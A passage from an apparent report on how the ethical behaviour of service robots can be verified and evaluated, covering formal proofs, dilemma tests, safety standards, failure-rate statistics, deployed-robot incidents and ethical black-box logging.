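Sensor errors are a bigger gap in the proof. The NAO got its positions from four tracking cameras around a small arena, so a proof like this would not help a museum robot that mistakes a wheelchair for a luggage trolley.

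Trials can expose errors that the proof cannot. Bremner and colleagues found that their robot wrongly predicted how long movements would take, so it approached the "human" from the side instead of meeting it where planned. It still prevented the accident because it revised its plan about once a second.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable surroundings and components that nobody can inspect among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. It also describes a trade-off developers make between explicit rules, which are usually easier to verify, and machine learning, which copes better with large problems. If a robot runs on a vendor's AI model, the museum can realistically hope for a proof about the coded rules around the model, such as "once the model reports a lost child, the robot always calls staff", but whether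 the model reports the child has to be tested.

### Testing with moral dilemmas

A proof takes the rules as given, so researchers need another way to judge whether the rules are any good. Many give the machine a moral dilemma and count the design a success if it responds in a particular way. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls this a "validation proxy" and finds four dilemmas in common use:

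- In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers on one track or one worker on another.
- In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it.
- In "cake or death", a machine that is still working out its own values must choose between baking a cake and killing someone, and can reason its way to the wrong answer.
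- In the lying dilemma, a care robot could use lies or guilt to get a patient to exercise.

None of these dilemmas would show whether a guide robot parks in front of lift buttons. A developer who knows a dilemma in advance can also write a rule for it, and a pass then shows only that the rule works in that case. Nallur accepts that the four may cover a narrow range of decisions and reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. More dilemmas would help widen the range, but he thinks the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test altogether is harder to answer. He expects engineers to keep using them anyway, because they want an objective benchmark and nobody has offered a better one.

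LaCroix (2022) is more critical in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, where his main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that collected almost 40 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. If developers score a car by how often it matches the most popular answer, they measure its agreement with the players, not whether it acts ethically. The players could be wrong, and people with easy internet access are overrepresented among them. The ASIMOV benchmark is open to the same objection, since its scores also measure agreement with human verdicts.

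How much this matters depends on the case. The 2020 survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* agrees that moral machines lack the clear standards that exist for thermostats, but warns against exaggerating the practical problem if the machines make only mundane decisions. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot shouldn't tell a stranger about a visitor's insulin, so popular opinion is a good enough standard in that case. It is much less convincing as a way to decide whether Alice or Bob should have the robot first.

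The judges can also be experts instead of a crowd. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues describe an "ethical Turing test" by Susan and Michael Anderson, in which five ethicists said whether they would have made the same decisions as the machine. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% and was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Arnold and Scheutz object that such a test checks only the decisions, not the reasoning behind them. For example, a robot could pass by saying nothing about the insulin, even if it was silent because its microphone had failed.

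The Andersons give a reasonable defence of judged cases in their reply to critics, which Poulsen and colleagues published. They say that not all ethical dilemmas are about life and death, and that developers can start from cases where the right action is clear. A museum could do this with 50 ordinary situations chosen by wheelchair users, parents and gallery staff. It should withhold some of these situations from the developers and vary the details so that a robot can't pass by recognising the scene.

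### Simulated visitors and real hardware

Simulation lets testers run thousands of encounters without putting anyone at risk. They can send a school group through a virtual doorway, cut the network connection or make the detector miss a wheelchair. Farrell and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a simulated warehouse to monitor whether a ceiling-mounted robot kept the required distance from a human worker.

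However, simulated people do only what a programmer expected them to do. A real child may climb on the robot when the simulation only had visitors walking around it. Simulations can also understate the limits of hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, which its developers checked against 20 requirements. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware on a physical test rig.

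Combining methods helps because each misses different faults. In another of these cases, a robot hands a table leg to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. A model checker can prove that the software never orders a release without all three signals, but checking that the grip sensor works requires a trial with real hands. The museum could likewise prove that its robot always calls staff after detecting a lost child, test the detection in simulated crowds, and then use actors to stage the situation in the gallery.

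### What a safety certificate covers

A supplier may offer a safety certificate instead of any of this evidence. ISO says the next edition of ISO 13482 adds information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control systems that prevent injury. Voting on the draft closed in November 2024, but the 2014 edition was still current in mid-2026. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for service robots in road traffic or for carrying people. A delivery robot that crosses streets would need further rules for that part of its job.

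UL 3300, an American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, is also a product safety standard. It covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury. A guide robot could meet both standards and still wait in a doorway, film a child or repeat a private question.

The new edition of ISO 13482 may leave gaps even on safety. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the update covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a Korean technology policy researcher, considers these omissions a problem. The criticism applies to some extent in restaurants, where the risk depends on what diners do as well as on the robot.

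Standards cover humanoids even less. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will apply to robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, but only in industrial settings. A committee was reviewing a draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, gives it a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which points to mid-2028. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook not only a robot's balance but also untrained users and the robot's emotional influence. Those last two omissions matter in a museum. For now, a museum that is offered a "certified" humanoid should ask which standard the certificate refers to and whether it covers public places.

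### What 750 clean tests can show

Suppose the museum's robot gets through 750 staged encounters without breaking a rule. Its true failure rate could be zero, but a robot that fails occasionally could also have been lucky. If it fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 750 is (1 − *p*)^750. This falls to 5% when

> (1 − p)^750 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.004

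The museum can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none of them failed. With 500 encounters a day, it still allows up to about 2 failures a day on average.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 500 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 24 a day |
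| 750 | 0.4% | about 2 a day |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | about 1 every 10 days |
| 547,000 | 0.00055% | about 1 a year |

At two minutes each, the tests in the last row would take about nine years of eight-hour working days. Staged encounters can therefore rule out frequent failures but not very rare ones. A single failure in the 750 tests would raise the bound from 0.4% to about 0.63%, or 3 failures a day.

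The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the encounters the robot will have, which randomly generated conditions don't ensure. Suppose a rule depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a tester sets each by tossing a coin, and the software fails for just one combination. That combination comes up once in 1,024 tests on average, so 750 tests have a 48% chance of missing it. If it describes 5% of real encounters at the museum, perhaps because wheelchair users often arrive with a companion at a busy doorway, the robot will fail 25 times a day. The bound of 2 failures a day applies only to encounters with the same mix of conditions as the coin-tossed tests.

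Coded rules can be tested on every combination of their conditions. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions have only about a million combinations. At the 1.68 milliseconds that De Sanctis and colleagues measured for evaluating their rules, a computer could check every result in half an hour against properties such as "never encourage a patient who is in pain". Nobody can list every combination of lighting, clothing and crowding in front of a camera, so perception still has to be tested on samples.

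A realistic sample can also miss failures that affect a small group. If 4% of visitors use wheelchairs or crutches, 750 typical encounters include only 30 with them. Thirty clean tests leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate for that group, so the robot might still block 2 of the 20 who come each day. To lower the bound to 1%, the museum would need about 300 staged encounters with people in this group, using different equipment. Three hundred runs with the same volunteer in the same wheelchair would add little after the first few, because they aren't independent.

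### When the vendor changes the software

A proof applies to a particular version of the software and a particular set of assumptions. If the vendor rewrites the decision module, someone has to run the proof again, which could take a minute or several days, judging by the NAO module. If the update changes only the perception software, the proof about decisions is still mathematically valid. But the new detector may miss people whom the old one found, which would make the proof less useful for predicting what happens at the doorway.

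Small changes need checking too. Nallur warns that a typing error in an ethical robot's scoring code could reverse its priorities, and in the shell-game experiment researchers deliberately caused such a reversal by changing one line.

Test results are harder to carry over to a new version. If the museum stages 60 encounters after each monthly update, by the end of the year it will have 720 tests without a failure, but they will be spread across 12 versions. Unless it can show that the updates didn't affect the behaviour it tested, only the latest 60 tests apply to the current version, and the upper bound on the failure rate is still 4.9%. This is especially hard to show when the update is a new cloud AI model, because the museum can't inspect what changed. Version control lets the museum choose when to restart the count, but it will still have to restart it.

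A safety certificate describes the product as the laboratory examined it. A new greeting is unlikely to matter, but a change to speed control or collision detection could undermine the basis of the certificate. The museum should ask the vendor which changes require a new assessment and who decides.

Some of the assumptions behind a proof can be checked while the robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns these assumptions into a monitor, which detects when they no longer hold and the robot is in an "unverified" state. For instance, the museum's monitor could compare the camera's count of people near a doorway with readings from a separate distance sensor. If the two began to disagree after an update, the robot could go to its waiting place by the wall until staff had repeated the tests.

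## How deployed robots have behaved

Once the museum's robot is at work, it meets people who are not taking part in a test. Some evidence about how deployed robots treat the public comes from the companies that sell the robots. Other evidence emerges by accident, as when a diner films a robot or a customer takes legal action. Each kind of evidence can show something about whether robots follow their ethical constraints, but most show little on their own.

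| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | What the company has promised | The robot may do something else |
| Survey of users | What people noticed and how they felt | Users can't see stored data or open servers |
| Public trial | That the robot can do a task in those conditions | Failed attempts and human help may go uncounted |
| Video of an incident | That something happened at least once | Shows neither the cause nor the frequency |
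| Lawsuit | Specific claims that someone can check | Nobody has proved them yet |
| Complete logs, checked by an outsider | How often the robot kept a limit | Omit whatever the robot failed to detect |

Evidence is useful for checking whether a robot kept its rule only if that evidence would look different had the robot broken the rule. Customers who like a friendly robot would probably like it just as much if it secretly stored their voices, so their praise is no evidence about storage. A record of every file the robot sent would look different if the robot had broken its rule.

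### A receptionist with covered cameras

The fullest survey comes from Østfold University College in Norway, where Oruma and colleagues set up an ARI robot as a receptionist. They followed SecuRoPS, a framework for the security, safety and ethics of social robots in public places. Its 14 phases start with asking what the deployer needs and include risk assessment, legal review, monitoring and a final review of lessons learned.

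The robot stood still and presented courses and campus life in English and Norwegian, using slides and videos. The researchers covered its cameras and ports. The robot invited people to type in their name and email address, and at the end it was to show them what it had collected and ask whether to keep the data.

Thirty-five volunteers took part, about half of them staff and most of the rest students. Twenty-two had never dealt with a social robot. The volunteers read an information sheet, used the robot and answered eight yes-or-no questions, with room for comments. The session took about 20 minutes.

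| Question | Positive answers | What participants could go by |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 80.0% | A robot that stood still in front of them |
| Privacy | 85.3% | Covered cameras, the information sheet |
| Protection from tampering | 89.7% | Covered ports, which they could inspect |
| Cybersecurity | 84.8% | Almost nothing |
| Usability | 79.4% | Their own attempt to use it |
| Accessibility | 60.6% | Screen height, no speech input |
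| Ethical behaviour and transparency | 82.4% | The slides, the request for a name |
| Compliance with data-protection law | 90.0% | The same request, the information sheet |

Several of these percentages are impossible with 35 answers, so some participants evidently skipped questions. The accessibility score is consistent with 20 of 33 people and the ethics score with 28 of 34, so one changed answer would move either score by about three points.

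The ethics question was also badly worded. It asked whether ARI showed "ethical behaviour (e.g. giving misleading or biased information)", but the example describes unethical behaviour. The question also covered transparency about data and allowed only a single yes or no answer, so respondents could not say that the robot was honest but vague about what it stored.

A better-worded question would still have tested very little, because this robot had few chances to behave badly. A strength of its design is that it could not block a doorway or film a child, and never had to choose between two visitors.

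Oruma and colleagues present the study as a validation of SecuRoPS and map their work onto all 14 of its phases. But participants had no robot built without the framework to rate for comparison, and an ordinary ARI with the same slides and friendly face might have scored just as well. The study does show that a small team can carry out such a framework on a commercial robot, which is worth knowing because so many ethical principles are never put into practice.

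### What a visitor can judge

Accessibility got the lowest of the eight scores, and that score is probably the most informative. Participants said that the screen was at an awkward height for wheelchair users and that the robot lacked speech input and sign language. Anyone at the desk can see these faults, and the screen height can be measured. The researchers asked participants about their age, gender, faculty and experience with robots, but not about disability, so many of those judging the screen height may have been imagining the problem. The college would have learned more by having five wheelchair users try to reach the keyboard.

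By contrast, when the survey asked about cybersecurity, most participants could not see any weakness that someone might exploit. Diners served by a BellaBot in August 2025 would not have seen one either, because the flaw was in Pudu's servers. The researchers also suspect that some participants took "cybersecurity" to mean the privacy of their data.

Legal compliance depends mostly on what happens after the visitor has left, such as who can read the stored name and whether a request to delete it works. Participants saw the robot ask for permission, which is relevant. But the information sheet had already told them that the robot would collect nothing through its cameras, so the 90% figure partly reflects what they had just read. They may well have been right, but the better evidence is that a Norwegian research-ethics service reviewed the protocol and that the cameras were covered.

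Several participants wanted the robot to say aloud that it complied with privacy law. Such a statement would be easy to add and would probably raise the score whether or not it was true. Eilik gave a similar assurance, which was false.

The researchers also observed that many participants hurried through the content and ignored the countdown timers, which ratings would not have revealed. A museum that plans to explain its robot's data practices on a screen should expect many visitors to skip the explanation.

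All 35 participants had agreed to take part, so the study has no responses from bystanders, such as students who walked past the desk and might have wondered whether the robot was listening. Although the survey was anonymous, the presence of a researcher at the participants' own college may also have made their answers more favorable.

### Twenty-four hours in a Shanghai shop

Trials can measure what robots do instead of what people think of them. For 24 hours from 10 am on 2 November 2026, six G2 humanoids made by the Chinese company AgiBot worked in a Shanghai convenience store open to customers. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired as Two Humanoid Workers Fail* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks during the livestreamed event. They greeted customers 683 times, fetched or delivered 369 items, did 277 shelf checks and restocking jobs, made 147 coffees, cleaned tables 128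 times and served 126 orders of hot food.

Each robot averaged one task every five minutes. Almost 40% of the tasks were greetings, which are much easier than handling hot food, and many customers would not have missed them.

Four of the six robots passed what the organisers called their probation. The robot assigned to patrol the shelves failed because it could not keep up with the shop's sales. The cleaning robot also failed. During the night shift it came across an overflowing rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and did not return, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, cited by Tech Times UK.

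For people nearby, the robot's trip outside matters more than the dirty tables, because pedestrians had even less reason than customers to expect a humanoid and staff inside could no longer watch it. The missing constraint is a simple boundary that the robot may not cross, whatever its task. A software map can include this boundary, and a tester can check it by putting an overflowing bin next to the door. The cause would still need investigating, since a robot that lost track of its position needs a different repair from one that went looking for somewhere to put the rubbish.

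A total of completed tasks doesn't show how much people helped. A robot that makes 147 coffees alone gets the same total as one that makes 147 with a technician freeing stuck cups and restarting its arm. To distinguish the two, the organisers would have to publish how many tasks each robot attempted and how often someone touched it, took over its controls or finished its job. Without those figures, the trial is good evidence that these robots can do shop work for a day, but weak evidence that they can do it unattended.

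The published tally is weaker still as evidence about ethical constraints, because it counts only the service provided. A robot could fetch 369 items and block the aisle during half of those trips, and the tally would not show it. One challenge came close to testing semantic safety, when participants asked the robots to tell regular Coca-Cola from the sugar-free kind, since a mistake that would be trivial for most customers could harm someone with diabetes.

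### A dance, a fright and a dead button

Some deployed robots have failed in ways that nobody thought to test. In March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing at a Haidilao hotpot restaurant in California to promote the film *Zootopia 2* knocked over tableware and scattered utensils across the diners' tables. Three employees struggled to restrain it, and Jacobs reports that its hands flung sauces around as they tried. Nobody was injured. The company said that the robot had not malfunctioned and had only been closer to the diners than usual.

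The company's explanation is more troubling than a fault would be, though many viewers took it as an excuse. If the company is right, the robot did exactly what it was programmed to do, and the stated design lacked a rule that the robot must not start to dance unless its arms have room. A person or a program should have checked the distance to the tables before the music began. A distance sensor or a line of tape on the floor could have provided that check.

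If the company is wrong and the arms moved in ways nobody had programmed, a better position would have reduced the damage but not fixed the fault. The video isn't enough to tell whether this happened, but a log could show whether the commands sent to the arm motors matched the planned routine. In either case, a second constraint visibly failed, because staff had no quick way to stop the robot.

At around 9 pm on 5 March 2026, a woman of about 70 was standing on a pavement in Macao, looking at her phone, when she noticed a humanoid robot directly behind her. *Policija u Macau privela*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports that police found the robot had not touched her and that she had no physical injuries but felt unwell from the shock. She asked to go to hospital and was discharged early the next morning. Videos show her shouting at the robot, which raises its arms,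 and then officers walking it away. Social media users called this the first arrest of a humanoid.

The robot, which observers believe was a Unitree G1, kept within every limit on physical contact and still sent someone to hospital. It needed a constraint about approaching people who haven't seen it, which the York team's format can express:

> IF a person ahead is facing away THEN pass at a distance
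> UNLESS there is no room to pass IN WHICH CASE stop well back and make a sound

The rule is easy to write but hard to apply in a crowd, where most people face away from the robot most of the time. A sudden sound might also have frightened her. But "do not stop directly behind someone" would have covered this case, and it needs only a camera that can tell a back from a face.

In 2019 a Knightscope security robot patrolled in Huntington Park, California, with an emergency button that did not reach the police. Someone who presses such a button may reasonably stop looking for other help, so a button connected to the wrong place can be worse than none. No ethical governor would have caught this fault, because it lay in where the call went. Pressing the button before the first patrol to check that a police officer received the call would have revealed it.

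In all three cases, a person with no technical training could have run the test that mattered, because the diners' table, the pedestrian's back and the button were all clearly visible.

### Who was driving

The humanoid in Macao belonged to a local education centre, and a man in his fifties was controlling it. He told police he was testing it for use in promoting the centre. The police warned him to take more care. They were right to hold him responsible, because the incident is evidence about his judgement and almost none about how the robot would behave without an operator.

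When a delivery robot pulls over for a wheelchair, pedestrians can't tell whether its software recognised the wheelchair or a remote operator, perhaps in another country, steered it. A museum that buys the robot because of such behaviour may find that an operator was responsible and that its contract doesn't include one.

Company descriptions can blur the difference between a robot without a human driver and one without human supervision. The *Safety & Privacy* web page of Serve Robotics, an American maker of delivery robots, advertises "No human safety driver in the loop". The Australian addendum to the company's *Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that staff supervise the robots remotely and may intervene. The two statements are compatible, since supervising a robot is not driving it, but a reader of the first would probably assume that nobody was watching the robots.

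People's sense of privacy can also depend on whether a robot has a remote operator, according to IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals. It recommends notices at the entrances to places where robots work. A notice that mentions cameras but not the remote operator leaves out what some visitors would most want to know.

Ethical constraints can still help when a person controls the robot remotely. A governor can check an operator's commands just as it checks a planner's, and could have stopped the Macao robot from walking up behind the woman. For the evidence to be useful, though, logs need to record who or what chose each movement. A trial could then report separately how the software performed alone and under supervision, and how often a person took over.

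### What delivery robots record

Whether a robot respects privacy is harder to observe than the behaviour described above, because a robot that stores faces looks the same as one that doesn't. On 9 October 2026 two customers in Chicago filed proposed class actions against Serve and its competitor Coco Robotics. La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* describes their allegations, which no court has tested.

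Mitchell Breidinger says he ordered groceries in September 2025 without choosing robot delivery, and had to stand close to a Coco robot to enter a code. Barry Schain says Serve robots brought him three orders. Both allege in lawsuits that the robots' cameras and laser scanners measured their faces and hands without the written notice and consent that an Illinois biometric data law requires. Coco and Serve deny collecting biometric data. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face* that the complaints also allege the robots scan people they pass on the pavement.

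Some of what the lawsuits describe matches the companies' own statements, which narrows the dispute:

| Allegation | What the company has stated |
|---|---|
| A remote operator watched the Coco delivery live | Coco's policy describes a "pilot" who views the video in real time |
| Serve uses video and sensor data to train AI | Serve lists AI training among its purposes for robot data |
| Coco shares robot data with OpenAI and others | Coco says it shares navigational data, without naming OpenAI in its reply |
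| The robots measure faces and hands | Both companies deny collecting biometric data |

The last row covers the central issue in the case. Serve's spokesperson added that its systems "are not designed to identify individuals", according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. That aim is reassuring, but it doesn't fully answer the allegation, because software could measure the shape of a face to avoid a collision without ever attaching a name to it. Someone would have to examine what the software extracts from the images and what it keeps.

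Coco's spokesperson also said that the company shares no data from the beginning or end of a trip under its data-sharing partnerships. If so, the shared data excludes the moment when a customer leans over the robot. This limit mainly protects customers, and does nothing for pedestrians who ordered nothing but pass the robot halfway through its trip.

Coco's *Privacy Policy* (2022) gives tracking, security and maintenance as the reasons for recording video, and adds that staff may watch it later for safety and quality checks. It does not list AI training among these uses, but elsewhere it allows Coco to use the information it collects to improve and create products. A pedestrian reading the policy could not tell whether this included footage of her.

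Serve's documents contradict each other more plainly. The *Safety & Privacy* page says the company collects "only what we need to navigate safely". The privacy notice lists video, audio and patterns of pedestrian movement, and the purposes it gives include training AI models, sharing marketing and analytics data with authorised third parties, and modelling human movement. None of these purposes is necessary for navigation. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2025) already contained the same section on robot data eleven months before anyone sued, so the lawsuits did not prompt the list.

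Serve Robotics offers bystanders the clearest protections in its Australian addendum. The company rules out facial recognition, says microphones record only when particular events trigger them, and promises visible notices with a scannable code on each robot. People who think a robot has recorded them can make a request or complain. By contrast, the section on American state privacy rights excludes information collected in public spaces. The robots in Chicago may well follow the Australian rules too, but pedestrians there can't hold the company to promises it made to people in Australia.

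Promises about how long footage is kept vary in the same way. After Los Angeles police asked for footage of an attempted robot theft, Serve's head of communications said the company regularly deletes its camera feed unless it has to keep it, according to 404 Media's *Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*. Knightscope sets a 30-day maximum for raw video on its security robots. An inspector can test Knightscope's promise by looking for files more than 30 days old, but can't test Serve's because "regularly" sets no deadline. Knightscope's limit covers only the copy on the robot, so the inspector should also ask how long footage stays on the servers.

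### From videos to a failure rate

Videos of delivery robots are popular. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) reports that three men in Sacramento got nearly 2.5 million views by filming themselves toppling one and slamming it on the pavement. View counts reflect how entertaining a video is, and the number of videos isn't a much better measure of how robots behave.

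Videos of robots blocking the pavement can't show how often this happens unless we know what share of blockages people film and post. Suppose a city's robots pass people a million times in a month, and pedestrians post five videos of blockages. If they film and post one blockage in ten, there were about 50 blockages, or 0.005% of passes. If they post one in 10,000, there were about 50,000, or 5%.

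Videos also favour failures that look funny or absurd, such as a dancing robot throwing sauce or a dozen delivery robots stuck on a pavement. A robot that keeps a record of a child's face for a year without anyone noticing gives people nothing to film. A video may also begin too late to show who was at fault. Delivery robots can't stand up again after a fall, so one lying across the pavement may be there because somebody tipped it over. It blocks wheelchair users either way, but its software may have done nothing wrong.

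Serve Robotics states that its robots recognise wheelchairs, strollers and people who use mobility aids, and will yield or leave the pavement so that nobody else has to move. Chicago residents have reported robots blocking pavements and crossings and creating obstacles for people with disabilities. One video can disprove a claim that something never happens, but these reports don't show how often robots block the way, and they don't always identify the company responsible. A fleet that yielded 99% of the time would still produce plenty of such reports. They are nevertheless a reason to question Serve's claim.

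To turn such reports into a rate, the city needs to know how often robots met people in each situation. The useful records are:

- encounters, counted separately for wheelchair users, small children and other groups
- how long each robot blocked a path, and whether someone had tipped or trapped it
- every remote takeover and every emergency stop
- the software version in use at the time
- each complaint, with its time and place and what the company found

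Chicago is in a good position to collect safety data on delivery robots. Its pilot programme, due to end in May 2027 unless the council changes the date, is meant to assess the robots' benefits and risks, and residents can already report problems through the city's 311 service. More than 4,600 people have signed a petition to halt the programme until the city has evaluated the robots' impact and can set rules. The petition's organiser first asked for safety and accessibility data. In March a Serve robot smashed the glass of a bus shelter, and a Coco robot hit another shelter days later. Both companies said they were investigating and took responsibility for the repairs, but two crashes in a month are hard to interpret without knowing how far the fleets travelled.

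Complaints and robot logs are each incomplete, but the city can learn something from their overlap. Suppose the logs for one district contain 40 blockages, residents reported 30, and 12 appear in both. The logs thus caught 12 of the 30 that residents noticed, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all blockages, there were about

> 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two sources miss different blockages. If both tend to miss blockages on quiet streets at night, the true number is higher than 100. The method also requires a complaint form that asks for the exact time, and a company that hands over its logs or lets an outsider search them.

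The museum can run a simpler check. For one week a month, an attendant could note each time the robot met someone in a doorway and whether that person had to wait, then compare the notes with the robot's log. If the attendant counted 200 meetings, 6 of which made someone wait, and the log recorded only 2 of those 6, the museum would know that its robot blocked people in 3% of that week's meetings and usually failed to detect it.

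## Records, responsibility and the law

Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot about 120 cm tall came up behind a 16-year-old girl near a fast-food restaurant in Cologne. According to the police account in CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, the robot touched her buttocks and repeatedly made thrusting movements towards her. Police suspect its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion of filming the encounter and commenting on it in a live stream. Officers found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it, along with both suspects' phones.

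The police then had to find out whether someone had steered the robot or programmed its movements in advance, or whether it had acted on its own. The owner claimed on TikTok that it had bumped into the girl by accident. Spider's Web's *Robot zaatakował nastolatkę i zachowywał się nieobyczajnie. Wkroczyła policja* (2026) reports that police have not confirmed his version, and that the short clip he posted shows the robot hitting her from behind but none of the gestures in the police account. Longer videos online appear to show the gestures after it hit her. ABP Live's *Humanoid Robot In Police Custody For 'Groping' 16-Year-Old Girl In Germany* describes footage in which one of the two shouts at the robot and pulls it backwards. He may have lost control of it, or he may have been performing for the camera.

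Prosecutors had charged nobody by 14 October. At the end of October, Internazionale (2026) reported that investigators were still trying to establish whether the two had programmed the robot. In a newspaper column on 12 November, *O caso do robot agressor*, Chan (2026) still called them suspects. Chan treats their motives as obvious, but no court has considered the case.

### Causing, controlling and answering for an act

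The robot's body caused the contact in all three scenarios, but the scenarios differ in who controlled the robot and who may be held responsible for the contact.

| How the robot came to move | Who controlled the contact | Who may have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steered it | The person with the controls | That person |
| Someone started a stored routine | Whoever chose the routine and the moment | That person, and perhaps whoever wrote the routine |
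| Its own software chose the movements | Nobody at that moment | Whoever took it into the crowd, and perhaps the manufacturer |

The robot does not appear in the last column. Winfield and Jirotka hold that an AI cannot itself be responsible, and Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) reports that criminal lawyers and ethicists agree that the machine is not to blame in the Cologne case. This does not settle which person is to blame.

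German law makes even the first scenario difficult. SBS News' *로봇이 성추행하고 SNS 생중계"…독일을 발칵 뒤집은 사건* reports that the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in a case that did not involve a robot, that sexual harassment in principle requires the offender's own body to touch the victim's. One German lawyer quoted in the article thinks contact through a robot therefore does not qualify, while another says using a robot as an extended arm makes no difference. Police are instead investigating a suspected insult on a sexual basis, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sexuelle Belästigung?* (2026). The lawyers disagree about which offence applies, but both would look for a human offender.

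The third scenario has a possible precedent. In Riyadh in March 2024, a humanoid robot's hand appeared to touch the back of a journalist's jacket. SBS News reports that the manufacturer, QSS, said the robot was operating autonomously and had not deviated from its expected behaviour. If so, nobody chose that contact, but people did design a robot that could make it and place it near visitors.

Human operators can also take the blame for errors they did not fully control, a problem described in research on "moral crumple zones" cited in *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). A museum attendant who is supposed to supervise five guide robots could easily end up in this position. To find out whether she could have prevented an accident, an investigator needs to know what the robot was doing and what she could see of it.

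### What an ethical black box records

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It stores sensor readings, motor commands, and the robot's decisions, with the date and time of each. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect how the robot behaves. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so an investigator can see how it reached a wrong decision.

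Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. It suggests these default rates:

| Data | How often | Distance a robot covers between records at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and short-range sensors | Every 2 seconds | 2 m |
| Camera image | Every 10 seconds, or less often | 10 m |
| User commands and the robot's replies | Whenever they occur | – |

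These rates suit a slow robot that keeps its distance, but they could miss the most important moment of an accident. If the robot touches someone for half a second, a sensor record every two seconds has a 25% chance of catching the contact, and a camera image every ten seconds has a 5% chance. A museum should have the box write an extra record whenever a touch sensor changes or someone presses the stop button.

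The draft also makes most of the useful fields optional. Each operational record must contain the time and a checksum, a short code for detecting errors, but it may leave out motor positions, sounds, images and decisions. If the robot logs a decision, the reason is optional too. The box must store the name and contact details of a responsible person, but it need not name the operator. It has one optional field for the robot's version and no separate field for an AI model's version, though manufacturers can add their own fields.

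When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. With images of the size in the draft's example, an eight-hour day at the default rate takes up less than 2 GB, so a 64 GB memory card would hold about 36 days of records. The museum could therefore keep images of its visitors for over a month at almost no cost, and would have to set a shorter limit if it wanted them deleted sooner.

The draft lists the robot's developers and operators as beneficiaries alongside investigators, but it doesn't say who may read the records. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage but doesn't protect against a dishonest owner, who could alter a record and calculate a new checksum. A museum that expects a dispute with its vendor should send copies of the log, or at least a tamper-evident fingerprint of it, to someone independent.

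### Two accidents in a laboratory

Accident investigators use interviews and company documents as well as logged data. Winfield and colleagues adopt the three questions that air accident investigators ask: what happened, why it happened, and what changes would prevent it from happening again. A team in Bristol and Oxford staged robot accidents with volunteers and had other volunteers investigate them, to find out how such investigations would work for robots.

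Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe one such exercise, from February 2024. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. In the scenario, a warehouse worker, Paul, gets into a scuffle while wearing it with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him on purpose, and Paul denies it. Paul carries on working alone, and the exoskeleton stops responding while he is lifting a box, which falls on his face.

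The black box recorded 12 values every second. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log. The interviews made them realise they had two accidents to explain. In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero, and they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but a real, unplanned fault had prevented the box from recording the sensors that measure the wearer's muscle activity.

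This result is relevant to Cologne because the log was a clear record of the machine but a poor one of the person using it. Police there mainly need to know what commands the robot received and from whom, which a record of its leg movements would not show.

This was only one exercise, with a planned power cut and a device that one person wears. The investigators also finished within a day, whereas a real investigation might take months. But their recommendations were practical. They suggested a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton freezing under load, an alarm for failed muscle sensors, and a minimum distance for co-workers. A museum could investigate its own near misses in the same way, such as a robot stopping just short of a child.

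### Levels of transparency

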